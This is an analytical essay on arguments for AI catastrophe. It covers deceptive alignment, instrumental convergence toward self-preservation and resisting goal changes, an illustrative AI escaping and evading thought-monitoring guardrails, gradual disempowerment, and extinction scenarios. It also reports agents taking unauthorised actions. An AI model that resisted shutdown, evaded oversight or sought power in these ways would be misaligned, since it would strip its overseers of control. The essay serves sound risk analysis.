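However, evolution is a crude trainer, with no goal and no way to inspect what a person was thinking. Developers can reward a model for honesty in millions of situations, notice when it behaves badly, and train it again. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that training hard against every visible attempt to seek power "goes a long way". He also notes that pretending to be aligned is a fairly specific behavior. A system would have to care about what happens after its release, expect to gain from the pretense, and avoid detection by people looking for it. He gives only a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use.

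This reply is weakest in its use of the word "visible", because training can only discourage what the trainers notice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which breaks Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can check, lists as a precondition that some AI systems will distinguish training from use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release. The game theorist Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years, and he doubts that anyone clearly predicted them. Developers have also reported agents taking unauthorised actions.

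If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behavior in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Recognizing a test does not necessarily mean the model is hiding something, and a safety failure is not the same as an attempt to take power.

### Why so many goals lead to power

Suppose an AI does end up with the wrong goal, even one as seemingly harmless as counting the grains of sand on a beach, like the machine in Bostrom's thought experiment. It would count better with more cameras, computers and electricity. It would also try to keep running, because it can't count once switched off. It would resist having its goal changed to counting shells, since that would leave the sand uncounted.

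Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different ultimate goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because those are useful for almost any goal. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. The researcher Steve Omohundro had described similar "basic AI drives" in 2008. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

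An AI has more reason to resist being switched off if its goal takes a long time to achieve. If the goal needs ten years of work and there is a 5% chance each year that people will switch the AI off, its chance of running for the full ten years is about 60% (0.95^10). Disabling the switch would raise that to nearly 100%. If the goal takes only an hour, the chance of being switched off in that time is about six in a million, so the AI would gain almost nothing by resisting and might get caught.

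Alexander Turner and colleagues put the idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal assigns values to the four outcomes at random, staying on is best three quarters of the time, because it keeps more options open. The theorems extend this result to much more complicated situations, without assuming that the AI values power for its own sake.

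But that proof depends heavily on the goals being random, and engineers don't choose goals at random, any more than they choose at random from Bostrom's space of possible minds. They could train an AI to value obedience, to care only about today's task, or to find certain means unacceptable whatever the end. The theorems also assume a perfect planner, which trained models are far from being. Carlsmith grants that developers might remove the worst forms of power-seeking, such as directly harming people, from a system that was still misaligned in other ways. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want. Such a machine would let someone switch it off, because the attempt would be evidence that it was doing something wrong.

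These are real possibilities, and "most goals" is a weaker claim about actual AI than it first appears. Still, each remedy has to work on a system that also has other tasks. Obedience conflicts with an ambitious long-term goal whenever people want to stop the AI before it has finished. Russell's machine is safe only while it is unsure what people want, and it will become more confident as it learns, whether or not it is right. A limited goal is the most reliable remedy, but it rules out much of what customers would pay for.

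Carlsmith argues that this premise makes AI different from other dangerous technology. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A misaligned AI with reason to seek power would work against the people trying to contain it because they would be in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

### Correcting it in time

Carlsmith is most hopeful about the last step. He expects failures to start small and grow. AI systems might first steal money and later seize control of infrastructure. People might contain each failure and learn from it. Companies would recall products, governments would pass laws, and a bad enough scare could bring worldwide bans that now seem out of the question. People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use much less nuclear power, and no one clones humans commercially.

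Acquiring power in the physical world also takes time. A misaligned AI could pay, persuade or blackmail people into working for it, and its copies might coordinate better than any human group. But new weapons and factories need laboratories, materials and experiments that can't be rushed. Conitzer quotes a related point from an Anthropic post, that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". People who regard AI as an ordinary technology put great weight on such delays.

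Yudkowsky and Soares think that practice on weak systems won't prepare engineers well enough for strong ones. Engineers can test their methods only on AIs that are too weak to take over, and then have to rely on those methods with the first AI that is strong enough, with no second attempt if they fail. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. They don't claim to know how the AI would win, but they expect that it would, just as a beginner playing against a chess program can predict who will win without being able to predict the program's moves.

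*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about how this might happen, in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer. As Conitzer describes it, Sable begins to think in something like a new language with different concepts, much as the language of science differs from that of folk theory. As a result, guardrails that look for bad thoughts miss them. The steps Sable takes to gain power are fairly mundane by comparison, presumably to keep the story accessible.

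The chess comparison assumes a lot, because a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent and sees the whole board, while an AI would start with humans controlling nearly everything and much of the relevant information hidden from it. It could still take control if its advantage in ability were large enough, so the outcome depends partly on how quickly that advantage grows and whether people have time to notice.

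METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes the assessment to mean that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help.

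Doubling the speed of AI research would not necessarily lead to a runaway. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, which adds to the total research effort and produces better AI. The loop speeds up only if each round gives at least as large a boost as the one before. Suppose the first improvement makes research 10% faster, and that extra speed leads to a further 8%, then 6.4%, and so on. The boosts would add up to no more than 50%. If each boost were larger than the last, they would keep growing until some other resource ran out.

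Computing power could limit progress, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Davidson says the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, since extra labor has already helped without hitting that limit. He thinks it could still slow progress later. The assessment strongly persuaded him that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately persuaded him that an intelligence explosion would follow. He still considers an explosion far from inevitable.

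Conitzer worries that correction may also become harder because people stop understanding what they are approving. Judges who decide on bail already find it hard to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant "high-risk". They would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that its even more capable successor is safe. He suggests that, at the extreme, asking people for their views might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

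A popular answer is to have AI do the checking by automating alignment research. Conitzer thinks some automation would be useful, but that handing over all the research is close to a contradiction. People would still have to get one last piece of alignment work right, which is building the AI that takes over the research.

Competition makes this worse. Carlsmith points out that a safer method may cost more or yield a less capable system, and that careful developers who accept these drawbacks can lose ground to careless ones. A misaligned AI might also behave well for years after its release, until open defiance was worth the risk, which would leave developers few small failures to learn from. A sudden leap in ability would remove much of the time his optimism depends on, though his argument doesn't require one.

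### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith calculated an overall probability for his version of the argument by dividing it into six steps and estimating the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had come true. Instrumental convergence is not a separate step because it is part of the reason for expecting misaligned systems to seek power. The last step is that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines roughly as an event that drastically reduces how good the future of civilization could realistically be.

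| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
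| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. The fifth step matters a good deal, because a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control. Carlsmith puts that damage at about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

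The result depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to each step. Someone who put all six at 90% would get about 53%, ten times Carlsmith's figure. Nobody has data that could settle whether the third step deserves 40% or 90%, so his figure is best read as a record of which steps he doubts. Using low and high values he found reasonable, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

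Carlsmith's calculation is still useful for seeing which estimates new evidence should change. Someone who thinks the progress of 2026 has nearly settled the first two steps can set them to 100%, which raises the product to about 10% if the other steps stay the same. To go much higher, that person would have to become more pessimistic about alignment or about people's ability to respond. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%, but that was in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

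Yudkowsky argues that calculations like this tend to commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so the more steps they list, the smaller the product becomes. They also fail to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him an even chance at each, or about 2% overall. But a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, and should get better than even odds at the fifth.

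Carlsmith responded to the complaint by reworking his argument into three steps. He put the chance that such systems become possible at 65%, the chance that safe ones are much harder to build at 35%, and the chance that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe at 20%. Multiplied together, these also give about 5%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he already knew his six-step answer and says he had grown used to thinking in those terms. He is right, though, that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, since some events do require a long chain.

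His figure also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve every step of the argument. For example, developers might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. But he also had doubts that don't belong to any one step. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered, and most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried about it.

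## How people could lose control without a takeover

Humanity could lose its influence even if no AI plotted against anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why governments, companies and cultures serve people as well as they do. The answer is partly that people vote and choose what to buy, and partly that these institutions can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a religion survives only if people pass it on. So even selfish rulers and greedy firms have had reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content.

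AI that can do people's work removes those reasons, even if nobody intends it to. A hospital that lets AI read its scans gets faster diagnoses. A manager who stops overruling the AI may make fewer mistakes. Each decision makes sense to the person making it, and a company that refused would mostly be losing business to its rivals. Together, these decisions could produce a society in which people do very little that anyone else depends on. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which they would call an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

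### A state that lives on AI revenue

Suppose the government of a country of ten million people collects $100 billion a year. About half comes from income tax and payroll contributions, as in many rich countries, and much of the rest comes from taxes on what people buy with their wages. Over twenty years, companies replace most of their staff with AI. Revenue from wages almost disappears, but a handful of AI firms now pay $250 billion a year in tax. The government can give every citizen $15,000 a year, which costs $150 billion, and still have as much as before for everything else.

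Then the AI firms ask for a river valley where 200,000 people live, to use its land and water for power stations and data centers. Twenty years earlier, if the government had cleared the valley, it would have lost the residents' taxes, their unions could have stopped the trains, and soldiers might have refused to evict them. (The Russian monarchy fell within days in 1917 after troops in the capital refused to keep shooting at crowds.) Now the residents pay almost no tax, have no jobs to strike from, and face machines instead of soldiers. The firms provide nearly all the government's income and can threaten to move abroad. The finance ministry's AI correctly forecasts that refusing the firms would be expensive.

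In this story, ministers have much more to lose by siding with the residents than they would have had twenty years earlier, even though nobody hates the residents and no AI disobeys an order. The residents can still vote, and they might win this dispute.

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives on income from oil or another resource instead of its people's work. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on the use of AI, compares states funded by AI to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for public health care and many government jobs. They are better evidence for a different worry, that a government can look after its citizens quite well while giving them little say. Saudi citizens, for example, don't elect a national parliament.

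Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That suggests institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, which supports the case in *Position* for passing a token tax early, while governments still need their citizens.

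AI revenue could still be worse for citizens than oil revenue. Oil states need people to staff their armies and ministries, but a state with capable enough AI might not. Unlike an oil field, an AI business could also move to another country if the government raised its taxes.

### How the losses feed one another

If people lost influence only in the economy, they could use politics to get it back, as workers have often done. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this becomes harder when people lose influence in several areas at once. Economic power shapes what people read and which laws pass, and changes in culture affect how people spend and vote. In the imaginary country, the AI firms could pay for election campaigns and own the news services. Voters elsewhere might then hear about the valley mainly in stories about cheaper electricity. If they elect a government that loosens the rules on AI,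 the firms grow richer and can spend more on the next campaign.

Until now, culture has had some limit on how harmful a successful idea can be, because an idea that ruins its believers also loses the people who spread it. AI systems that write and pass on ideas by themselves would weaken that limit.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some early evidence about AI's influence on individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for cases where the chatbot risked distorting someone's beliefs or values, or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. This shows that people can like an influence that is bad for them, but it is far from showing that a society is losing control of its culture.

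*Who's in Charge?* also suggests that people will lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Such a team might win because it is faster, while the AI shapes more and more of the team's work. It would be hard to tell when machines took over from people, since a person would still be signing the work.

One weakness of the argument is that people might resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the accounts it examines, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing strikes, financial crises or bans while people still had the power to act. The argument works best if the losses are slow, or comfortable enough that few people resist. If AI put half the workforce out of work within two years, the reaction might stop the loss of control.

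### Competition as natural selection

Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might hand their work to AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, asks which AIs would end up with it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies acts on AI much as natural selection acts on animals. He relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

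- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differences in survival:** some kinds last longer or leave more copies than others.

The conditions for natural selection don't require living things, and AI systems seem to meet them all. Companies build many different models and reuse code, data and designs from earlier ones, and customers abandon the models that do badly.

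Hendrycks then considers which AIs get copied. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it will sometimes win business that the first loses. Or a company might run one AI that is easy to switch off and another that has become part of its payroll system and power supply. When managers want to cut costs, they will probably switch off the first. The second can survive this way without wanting to. If this happens often enough, the systems that remain will tend to be hard to remove and good at gaining influence.

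Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish" in the biological sense, meaning that they spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it automates a job and leaves someone unemployed. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach and less sinister than it first sounds.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the argument confuses wild animals with domesticated ones. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he points out that dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, but breeders have made most of them friendly by not breeding from dogs that bite. Biologists call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and by that standard today's AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to build and release. Boudry and Friederich's journal article, *The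 Selfish Machine?*, adds that engineers borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas natural selection works mostly through small changes passed from parent to offspring. Market competition needn't favor dangerous products either. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because people select AI for being useful, they should expect it to be submissive, and that the real danger is flattery that confirms people's unrealistic beliefs.

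Lewontin's conditions can still hold when developers choose traits deliberately, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. But those choices can keep evolution from producing selfishness, provided that developers notice a bad trait and are willing to give something up to remove it. Hendrycks replies that developers under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so competition still mostly determines which traits are selected. Dog breeding gives him some support. Breeders gave pugs flat faces because buyers liked them, and many pugs now have trouble breathing, though nobody intended that.

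Boudry's reply is strong against the idea that the market will breed rebellious machines, since a rebellious machine is a bad product, but it is much weaker against gradual disempowerment. Passengers notice when an airline's planes crash, but a customer who buys a slightly better AI doesn't notice the slight loss of human influence that results, and other people bear most of that loss. Even a perfectly obedient AI would leave people with nothing to do that anyone needed if it did every job.

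These arguments have been made mostly in words. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about that in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) and asked for a formal model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) provides one, and finds that selection can favor a mixture of behavior that benefits people and behavior that doesn't. A made-up example shows how a mixture can do better than either behavior alone. Suppose helpful AIs triple in number in one kind of year and shrink to a fifth in the other, while self-directed AIs do the reverse. If the two kinds of year alternate, either type alone shrinks by 40% every two years, because 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A lineage that splits evenly between the two behaviors in every generation grows by 60% every year, because the average of 3 and 0.2 is 1.6. Under other conditions in the model, selection favors no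 helpful behavior at all. The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the answer depends on conditions researchers could try to measure.

According to Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. Boudry agrees with them that AI would be dangerous if it escaped human control over its copying, but he thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest. Their paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes controls on AI replication to prevent such scenarios.

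### Whether people will always have something to sell

Many economists would object that people can't become economically useless, because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 pages or clean two rooms, while a person can write one page or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 50 pages of writing for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. Both sides gain if the person cleans and the machine writes. The same reasoning applies however good the machine becomes, so some trade always benefits both.

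The principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone could live on. Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $1, and employers can rent as many machines as they like. No employer will pay a person much more than $1 for that hour. Someone who worked 60 hours a week would earn about $60, which in the United States might not cover even a cheap diet, let alone rent. If the machine's price fell to ten cents an hour, they would earn about $6. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same limit in a formal model, where a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine. People earn more only if they have some advantage over the machine that firms will pay for.

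The economist Noah Smith gave the best defense of the objection in 2024, pointing out that computing power may stay scarce. If an hour of machine time could earn $1,000 in drug research, nobody would use it to clean rooms, and human cleaners might be paid very well. The $1 wage depends on companies being able to keep building machines until an hour of machine time costs little more than the hardware and electricity. High profits would give them a strong incentive to try. If land and energy then became the limit, the machines' owners would bid against everyone else for the land and energy that people need for food and heating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which capable AI workers flood an economy whose physical resources remain limited, and wages fall below subsistence.

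Cheap machines would also make many things cheaper. Legal advice and films might cost almost nothing. Food prices would probably fall less, because growing food takes land and water.

Wages might not give much warning. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy that automates one task after another. In their model, wages stay high as long as workers are scarce relative to capital such as machines. Past a certain threshold, labor and capital become interchangeable, and wages drop sharply to what the capital would earn. Good wages over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that people will stay valuable.

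Such results depend on whether machines replace workers or make them more productive. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that human wages fall to zero as AI fully replaces human labor, but its own formula implies that they rise. The formula makes the human wage proportional to L₁^(β₁−1) × L₂^β₂, where L₁ is human labor, L₂ is AI labor, and β₁ and β₂ normally lie between 0 and 1. The first exponent is then negative and the second positive, so the wage rises both as human labor becomes scarcer and as AI labor grows. The wage collapses only under a different formula that allows machines to substitute for people.

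*AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that people will keep work that involves judgment, creativity, leadership, complex problem-solving and dealing with other people. Some of that list already looks out of date, because AI has solved many mathematical problems. Work that customers value because a person does it is safer, since someone who wants a human priest or singer won't accept a cheaper machine. But the customers need money too. If people earned their living only by singing to and caring for one another, they would still have to buy food and electricity from firms run by machines, and they would need another source of money to do it.

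### Horses, owners and voters

Horses show that a worker can keep a comparative advantage and still lose the job. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution began, and had fallen below two million by 1924. Steam engines had left horses plenty to do, but the internal combustion engine took over their remaining work. Clark observed that the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

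The comparison with horses works for wages but for little else. Horses owned nothing, and when they stopped being useful, their owners bred fewer of them, whereas people own houses, land, pension funds and shares, and make the laws. If machines did all the work, the income would go to whoever owned the machines and the resources they use, and those owners would at first be human. Someone with $500,000 of shares that pay 5% a year would receive $25,000 a year without working.

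Most people have far less than that. The poorer half of American households own about 1% of the country's shares. Ownership could protect humanity as a whole while leaving most people dependent on a few owners, unless governments spread the shares or the income more widely.

Governments could certainly afford to support people by taxing firms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions the possibility that AI will raise economic growth to 25% a year or more, which would double output about every three years. If output grew tenfold, a 5% tax would raise half as much as the whole economy produces today. The difficulty is political. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state, because someone has to make sure the government keeps taxing firms and paying people after it no longer needs those people. Property has a similar weakness, since a title to land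 or shares has value only if courts and police enforce it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The treatment of pensioners is evidence for this view. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to be old one day, and human officials still count the votes and carry out the laws. Nobody knows how well voting would work if almost everyone did little paid work and machines ran the ministries.

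Humans could also become a minority of the electorate, as in a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in which robots become legal persons. That seems less likely than the slower ways of losing control, because human voters or their representatives would first have to give robots the vote.

Mowshowitz endorses the gradual disempowerment argument. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that he knows of no good solution and that all the known options seem horrible. Kulveit and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They suggest, among other things, developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and could keep up with the pace of other AIs. The residents of the valley could have a delegate that read ten thousand pages of planning documents overnight, found a mistake in the forecasts and bargained for better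 terms.

A delegate like that would make votes and property rights more useful, because people could understand what they were being asked to give up. But it would have to be aligned with the person it represents, and the AI firms could afford better delegates than the residents could. A resident who couldn't follow the negotiations would have to judge the delegate largely by its own explanations. In *Who's in Charge?*, users often gave their best ratings to the conversations most likely to mislead them.

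## Whether losing control would mean extinction

AI systems could end up in charge of the world, by force or by default, and still leave people alive. Conquerors usually want land, taxes or obedience, and seldom kill everyone they defeat. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered within a day. Anyone who expects AI to cause extinction has to explain why it would try to kill everyone, or what else it would do that nobody could survive.

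### How hard it would be to kill everyone

A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 alive. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) cites an estimate that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,100, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.99995% of humanity. Survivors would also need to be near one another, because 820,000 people scattered in groups of ten might die out anyway. But the most likely survivors include whole communities on remote islands.

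Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, wrote an article summarising a study he carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it by looking for such a scenario. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

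Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI fired them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team was more worried about engineered disease. They thought it could in principle be deadly enough to threaten the species, though an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves once the danger was clear. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but the team couldn't rule out that an AI might deliberately alter the climate so drastically that nowhere was habitable. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

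According to the team, an AI could cause human extinction only if it did four things: aimed at extinction, gained control of the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after human society had collapsed. The last requirement gives people some protection for now, since an AI that killed the people who run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. That protection would disappear once robots could do those jobs.

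Present AI systems fall well short of being able to cause human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world. It says AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, so these abilities are no longer purely hypothetical.

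A superintelligence might think of a fourth method that three people at RAND did not, but nobody can test this objection, and it would apply equally to any reassuring study. The requirement that the AI must aim at extinction is easier to challenge, because people have wiped out many species without intending to.

### Industry that leaves no room for people

An AI in permanent control of the planet wouldn't need to kill everyone at once. In the RAND study, survivors matter because they could regroup and rebuild. Under such an AI, they could rebuild only as far as it allowed, and it would have centuries to act.

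In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that AIs would probably kill people as a by-product of industrial expansion if they had effectively all the power and no reason to keep humans alive. He mentions factories that boil the oceans or machines that take the planet apart for materials.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so this heat warms the planet very little, far less than carbon dioxide does. Suppose an AI's factories started at 20 terawatts, ran on nuclear fusion, and doubled their energy use every year. Within 13 years they would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would have to warm by roughly 50°C to shed twice as much heat as before, and extra water vapour would add to that warming. At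 10% growth a year, the factories would take about 90 years to reach that level. The AI could avoid this by moving its factories into space, but it would need a reason to do so.

Extinction could also happen without a takeover, if firms run by machines outbid people for farmland and water. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* said in a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future center that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", either quickly or gradually, and that this might be more likely than not. In the gradual case, there might be no single AI able to spare anyone, because a firm that didn't buy the farmland would lose it to a competitor.

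RAND's finding is good evidence that some people would survive a war or a plague, but it is weak evidence about how long people would survive under AI systems that kept expanding. That depends on whether those systems would limit their expansion for our sake.

### Why a tiny cost might still be too much

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain usable energy, and the AI would take that energy as long as it was worth the effort. It could do this and mine asteroids too, so Soares rejects the common reply that an AI would leave us alone because space contains far more energy and material than the Earth. Soares adds that the AI might kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence that could rival it, since killing them might be easier than watching them forever.

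Yudkowsky makes the same argument about sunlight. He imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap in the shell. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, and by the time sunlight reaches us it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

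πr² / 4πd² = (6,400 / 150,000,000)² / 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 from his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send you the money unless he wants to. Similarly, AIs that left a gap in the shell would have slightly less energy for everything else they wanted, and the size of the solar system gives them no reason to accept that loss.

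Soares thinks trade wouldn't protect humanity either. People would have to offer the AIs something worth more than what the AIs could make themselves with the same sunlight, and working horses failed a similar test once engines could replace them. He adds that the horses still around are mostly there because some people like them.

The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair, because billions of people could ask him for money. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost about $630 billion, far more than he has. An AI might find only one inhabited planet that needs sunlight. Yudkowsky would reply that it could still think of billions of other uses for that light. He also means the comparison to refute only the idea that AIs will leave us alone because space is big, and it does refute that. It doesn't settle whether an AI would want to spare us.

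Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one AI that wants all the sunlight it can get. He argues that companies would not stop at AIs that are satisfied with less. If a company's AI wandered off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect ambitious AIs, but an AI can work very hard for a customer without wanting all the sunlight it can get.

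### How little concern might be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment under Soares's post. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but that Soares and Yudkowsky are far too sure it would kill everyone. He also thinks they have skipped the most important question, whether an AI would care about people even slightly.

Christiano estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of what it would lose by sparing people would come from delay, since it would have to expand more carefully to keep the Earth habitable. He guesses that the delay would be about a month. With so little at stake for the AI, even a very weak preference could decide whether it spares them. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting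 the environment, on animals, and on honouring gods they don't believe in.

Humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know of, care a little about weaker creatures. One example is limited evidence, but Christiano sees no reason to think AI would be a million times less kind, and some reasons to expect a little kindness. Developers train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward the models for at least appearing considerate. This seems a strong argument against being nearly certain that AI would retain no concern for humans.

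Christiano also thinks an AI might have selfish reasons to spare people. It might one day meet an alien civilization that cared about them and would trade for their safety. It might also suspect that its victory wasn't real. If people somewhere had kept control of their own AI, they could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that treated humans well. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people if doing so took almost none of its resources.

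These bargains are hard to evaluate because they depend on beings nobody has met and on how an AI would reason about them. Soares grants that an AI might record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but he doubts that distant benefactors would spend their resources on us when they could want so many other things. He also points out that most people would call it dying if their body were destroyed and a copy of them were started up in an alien zoo.

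### Caring about people in the right way

Soares's main answer is that getting an AI to care about us a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely, because the hard part is getting it to care about the right thing, even slightly. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But a powerful AI could act on that concern by creating something it liked better than existing people. Similarly, people are fond of dogs, and over thousands of years they have turned wolves into spaniels, which wolves might not have wanted.

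When the two debated this again, Soares said that if humans met a young alien species, they would probably want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes noticing when the creatures you are helping hate what you are doing, and then trying something else. He said you don't need a perfect theory of someone's good to realise that they would rather not be murdered. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view, saying he now gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive but warp them.

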